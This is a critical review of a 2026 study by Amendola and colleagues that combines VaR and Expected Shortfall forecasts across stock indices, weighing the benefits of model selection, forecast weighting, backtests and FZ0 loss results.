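Amendola and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in the 2026 revision of their study. They forecast VaR and ES at τ = 2.5% and 1% for nine stock indices, using data from about 2013 to mid-2022. The test period ran from December 2018 to June 2022 and included 876 days for the S&P 500 and 797 for the Shanghai Composite.

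The model universe had three parts:

- The 18 parametric models combine six volatility equations with three treatments of the tail: a normal distribution, a normal distribution corrected for skewness and fat tails, and a Student t. Three of the volatility equations use intraday data.
- The nine semi-parametric models include three CAViaR models based on daily returns and three that use intraday volatility. The other three add a monthly index of uncertainty about economic policy.
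- The five historical simulations use windows of 25 to 500 days.

Each of the six combinations pairs one of the two selection losses with one of the three weighting schemes. The four benchmarks use all 32 models: the simple average, the median, and Taylor's relative score and minimum score combinations.

These benchmarks can separate the effect of selecting models from the effect of weighting them. The first version of the study could not do this because it compared the selected pools only with the mean and median of all the models.

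### Six backtests

Every forecast also had to pass six backtests:

- Kupiec's unconditional coverage test checks whether the number of exceedances is compatible with τ.
- Christoffersen's conditional coverage test also checks whether an exceedance changes the probability of another one the next day.
- Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test checks whether earlier information, such as past exceedances or the VaR forecast, helps to predict exceedances.
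- Bayer and Dimitriadis's strict ES regression models the mean return in the tail as a linear function of the ES forecast and tests whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one.
- Their auxiliary ES regression tests the same two values but also uses the VaR forecast.
- Their strict intercept test fixes the slope at one and checks whether the intercept is zero.

A forecast passes if none of the six tests rejects it at the 5% level. If each test wrongly rejects a perfect forecast 5% of the time, that forecast has a 70% to 95% chance of passing all six, depending on how much the tests overlap. Over nine indices, it would pass 6.3 to 8.6 times on average.

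### How often each combination succeeded

The next table gives, for each forecast, the number of indices on which it passed all six backtests, the number on which it entered the evaluation MCS at α = 0.25, and the number on which it did both. The last two rows show individual CAViaR models that use different intraday measures of volatility.

| Forecast | τ = 2.5% | τ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, all models | 5 / 6 / 3 | 5 / 6 / 3 |
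| Equal weights, MCS | 6 / 8 / 5 | 4 / 7 / 3 |
| Equal weights, recency-weighted MCS | 5 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 6 / 3 |
| Relative score, all models | 5 / 8 / 5 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Relative score, MCS | 5 / 9 / 5 | 7 / 6 / 5 |
| Relative score, recency-weighted MCS | 7 / 9 / 7 | 7 / 7 / 6 |
| Minimum score, all models | 5 / 6 / 3 | 4 / 7 / 4 |
| Minimum score, MCS | 6 / 7 / 4 | 4 / 7 / 3 |
| Minimum score, recency-weighted MCS | 6 / 9 / 6 | 5 / 7 / 5 |
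| Median, all models | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 7 / 3 |
| CAViaR with realised kernel | 6 / 7 / 5 | 5 / 7 / 5 |
| CAViaR with bipower variation | 6 / 8 / 5 | 4 / 8 / 4 |

The best combination applies relative score weights to models selected with the recency-weighted loss. It met both criteria on seven indices at τ = 2.5% and on six at τ = 1%. Relative score weighting of all 32 models met both criteria on five indices at each level, as did the best individual model, the CAViaR model with the realised kernel. Amendola and colleagues conclude that their combinations outperform the competing methods.

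These totals overstate the advantage over relative score weighting. At τ = 1%, both versions passed the backtests on seven indices and entered the evaluation MCS on seven, but one version did both on six indices and the other on five. Selecting models with the equally weighted loss did not increase the number of indices on which both happened at either risk level.

At τ = 2.5%, one of the additional successes was on the Shanghai Composite, where the best combination narrowly passed the dynamic quantile test at the 5% level (p = 0.07) and relative score weighting of all models narrowly failed it (p = 0.04). Both passed the other five tests easily.

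### Separating selection from weighting

A count gives narrow and severe failures equal weight, so the mean FZ0 losses are more informative. The next table lists them at τ = 2.5% for the S&P 500 and the Shanghai Composite; lower values are better.

| Weights | Index | All 32 models | MCS | Recency-weighted MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | S&P 500 | −3.524 | −3.578 | −3.592 |
| Equal | Shanghai | −3.429 | −3.458 | −3.469 |
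| Relative score | S&P 500 | −3.614 | −3.609 | −3.609 |
| Relative score | Shanghai | −3.472 | −3.478 | −3.480 |
| Minimum score | S&P 500 | −3.517 | −3.571 | −3.597 |
| Minimum score | Shanghai | −3.429 | −3.452 | −3.481 |

With equal weights, selection lowered the mean loss by 0.054 on the S&P 500 and by 0.029 on the Shanghai Composite. Using the recency-weighted loss increased these gains to 0.068 and 0.040. Selection should help a simple average because excluding a poor model is the only way to reduce its influence.

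Relative score weights achieved more without removing any models, lowering the loss by 0.090 on the S&P 500 and 0.043 on the Shanghai Composite compared with the simple average of all 32. Adding selection to these weights raised the loss by 0.005 on the S&P 500 and lowered it by 0.006 on the Shanghai Composite. Each of these two changes adds up to less than 5 over the whole test period. In the first section's worked example, a single day with a −3% return changed the relative performance of the two models by 9.1, so neither change is evidence for or against selection.

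The exceedance counts support the same conclusion. The p-values of Kupiec's test on the S&P 500 imply 25 exceedances when relative score weighting is applied to all models and 26 when it is applied after selection, compared with an expected 21.9.

Good weights can make selection redundant because they already give poor models very little influence. On the S&P 500, the mean loss of the weakest GARCH models with intraday data was about 0.8 higher than that of the best CAViaR model. Over a training window of 1,000 days, a gap of this size would reduce a model's weight to 2% of the best model's, even with ψ as low as 0.005, so removing the model would hardly change the forecast.

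Minimum score weights benefited from selection about as much as equal weights did. Without selection, they did no better than equal weights on either index. Selection with the equally weighted loss lowered their mean loss by 0.054 and 0.023 on the two indices, and selection with the recency-weighted loss lowered it by 0.080 and 0.052. Selection most likely helped because fewer models leave fewer weights to overfit. A penalty on unequal weights, such as Taylor and Wang's, might have achieved part of this improvement without removing any models.

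Even after selection, minimum score weights did not clearly beat the simpler relative score weights. They were 0.012 worse on the S&P 500 with the recency-weighted loss and 0.001 better on the Shanghai Composite. These results give little reason to add the training MCS to relative score weights, but a much better reason to add it to a simple average or to minimum score weights.

### Little benefit at the 1% level

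The benefit of selection largely disappears at τ = 1%. With equal weights, selection left the number of indices on which the combination met both criteria at three, and reduced the number on which the combination passed all six backtests from five to four. At τ = 2.5%, selection with the equally weighted loss raised the first count from three to five and the second from five to six.

This agrees with Bauer's simulations, in which the test removed the wrong models much more often at τ = 1%. Relative score weights gave better results, with seven successful sets of backtests at this level, but the combination of all 32 models did equally well, so the good result comes mainly from the weights.

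Despite its short memory, the recency-weighted loss raised the joint counts for relative score and minimum score weights at both risk levels, compared with selection based on the equally weighted loss. It did not help with equal weights. One possible explanation is that loss-based weights limit the influence of a model that survived selection by chance, while equal weights do not. Another is that fast adjustment helped in this test period, which had one very large crash and recovery.

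### How few exceedances the results depend on

At τ = 2.5%, the expected number of exceedances is 21.9 for the S&P 500 and 19.9 for the Shanghai Composite. At τ = 1%, it is 8.8 and 8.0. The backtests therefore leave a wide margin for error. For 876 days, Kupiec's test accepts these numbers:

| τ | Expected exceedances | Accepted at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 21.9 | 14 to 31 |
| 1% | 8.8 | 4 to 15 |

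A model whose exceedances occur one and a half times as often as they should at τ = 1% would still pass this test about 75% of the time. The other tests can detect different errors, such as clustered exceedances or an ES forecast that understates losses, but they also depend on a small number of days with large losses.

Entering the evaluation MCS is also weak evidence, because about half the candidates did. On average, the set kept 22 of the 42 forecasts for each index at τ = 2.5% and 21 at τ = 1%. It removed many more forecasts than in Bauer's simulations, probably because the candidates included some very poor models. At τ = 2.5%, the best combination entered on all nine indices, but relative score weighting of all 32 models entered on eight.

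Nine indices also provide less information than nine independent experiments would, because the crash of March 2020 falls within the test period and affected stock markets worldwide. A method that happened to respond well to that crash could succeed on many indices at once.

Amendola and colleagues defend their conclusion by pointing to consistent results across indices. At τ = 2.5%, selection raised the number of indices on which a combination entered the evaluation MCS for all three weighting schemes. With the recency-weighted loss, the count rose from six to eight for equal weights, from eight to nine for relative score weights and from six to nine for minimum score weights. An improvement in all three schemes is harder to attribute to chance than a small difference in one, though the schemes share many of the same models and days. At τ = 1%, selection changed none of the counts.

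### The best of six combinations

The researchers compared six new combinations and highlighted the best performer. Even if all six were equally good, one would probably stand out by luck.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each combination has a 5/9 chance of meeting both criteria on an index, which is the success rate of relative score weighting without selection, and that results are independent across indices. A given combination would then succeed on at least seven indices 16% of the time, and at least one of six independent combinations would do so 64% of the time. The six combinations in the study are closely related, so the chance that at least one of them would do so is between 16% and 64%.

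Comparing the selected pool directly with relative score weighting of all models is no more decisive. At τ = 2.5%, the selected pool has two more successes. If the two methods were equally good and their results differed on only two indices, there would be a one-in-four chance that both differences favoured the selected pool.

Selecting models with the Model Confidence Set lowered the mean loss for equal and minimum score weights on both indices in the loss table, with either version of the loss. This pattern does not depend on which of the six combinations came first, so it matters less here that the winner was chosen after the fact.

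### One loss for selection and evaluation

The researchers use FZ0 to select the models, to calculate the relative score weights, and to compare the finished forecasts. Each day's selection and weights use only earlier losses, so no test returns are used before they occur. But methods tuned to FZ0 have an advantage when they are also judged by FZ0, and another strictly consistent loss could rank the forecasts differently.

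The backtests are a useful safeguard because they check the number and timing of exceedances and the level of ES without using FZ0. At τ = 2.5%, the best combination entered the evaluation MCS on all nine indices and passed all six backtests on seven. Only two other forecasts passed all six on seven indices, a simple CAViaR model and a GARCH model with a corrected normal distribution. But the CAViaR model entered the evaluation MCS on only four indices, which shows that a forecast can pass the backtests without having a competitive loss.

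Evaluating the same combinations with several strictly consistent losses, as Taylor and Wang did with theirs, would test this objection directly.

### Competition from individual models

On the S&P 500, an individual model had the lowest mean loss. This was the CAViaR model with bipower variation, an intraday measure of volatility that is less sensitive to sudden price jumps. Its loss was −3.635, compared with −3.614 for the best combination. On the Shanghai Composite, a GARCH model with five-minute data and a corrected normal distribution had the lowest loss, at −3.486, compared with −3.481 for the best combination.

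At τ = 1%, two CAViaR models with intraday data each entered the evaluation MCS on eight indices, more than any combination did. One passed all six backtests on five indices and the other on four, while the best combination passed all six on seven.

The usual argument for combining forecasts is that a risk manager in 2018 could not have known which model would have the lowest loss. The GARCH model that came first on the Shanghai Composite had a loss of −3.510 on the S&P 500, higher than all six of the new combinations. It also passed all six backtests on only two indices at τ = 2.5%. The best combination was within 0.026 of the lowest loss on the S&P 500 and within 0.006 on the Shanghai Composite.

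This reply is less convincing against the CAViaR model with bipower variation. Its loss on the Shanghai Composite was only 0.013 higher than the winner's, so its average loss over the two indices was lower than that of every combination. Researchers also had good reasons before 2018 to expect intraday data to improve volatility forecasts. A risk manager might therefore have chosen this type of model without hindsight, though not necessarily this version.

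To settle the question, the study needs another benchmark, which Taylor and Wang included in theirs and which uses the individual model with the lowest past loss each day. A combination that cannot beat this benchmark offers little beyond switching to whichever model has done best so far.

### The first version of the study

The first version of the study covers two indices, with a longer test period, from January 2017 to mid-2022, and no burn-in. The next table gives the mean FZ0 losses and the number of exceedances at τ = 2.5%.

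| Forecast | S&P 500 loss | Exceedances | Shanghai loss | Exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, all models | −3.652 | 43 | −3.536 | 45 |
| Equal weights, MCS | −3.675 | 50 | −3.623 | 40 |
| Equal weights, recency-weighted MCS | −3.705 | 43 | −3.602 | 34 |
| CAViaR with bipower variation | −3.750 | 38 | −3.670 | 39 |

Selection again improved the simple average on both indices. But on the S&P 500, selection with the equally weighted loss raised the number of exceedances from 43 to 50, further above the expected 33.8. The selected pool failed the three backtests that concern VaR, while the average of all the models passed all six backtests. On the Shanghai Composite, selection brought the number of exceedances closer to the expected 33.1.

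The mean loss and the backtests can disagree in this way because FZ0 also gives a lower loss to forecasts that become more cautious at the right time. Still, the S&P 500 result shows that a pool with a better average score can understate risk more often.

Weighting the selected models in proportion to their losses, a scheme dropped in the revision, changed the mean loss by at most 0.001. The individual CAViaR model in the table beat all four combinations on both indices.

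Amendola and colleagues also point out that the combined VaR forecasts usually varied less over time than those of the best individual models. This could help a bank avoid abrupt changes in its capital requirement. On the S&P 500, the standard deviation of the VaR forecast was 1.3 percentage points for the pool selected with the equally weighted loss and 1.6 for the CAViaR model with bipower variation. However, it was 1.8 for the pool selected with the recency-weighted loss, even though that pool had the better loss of the two on this index.
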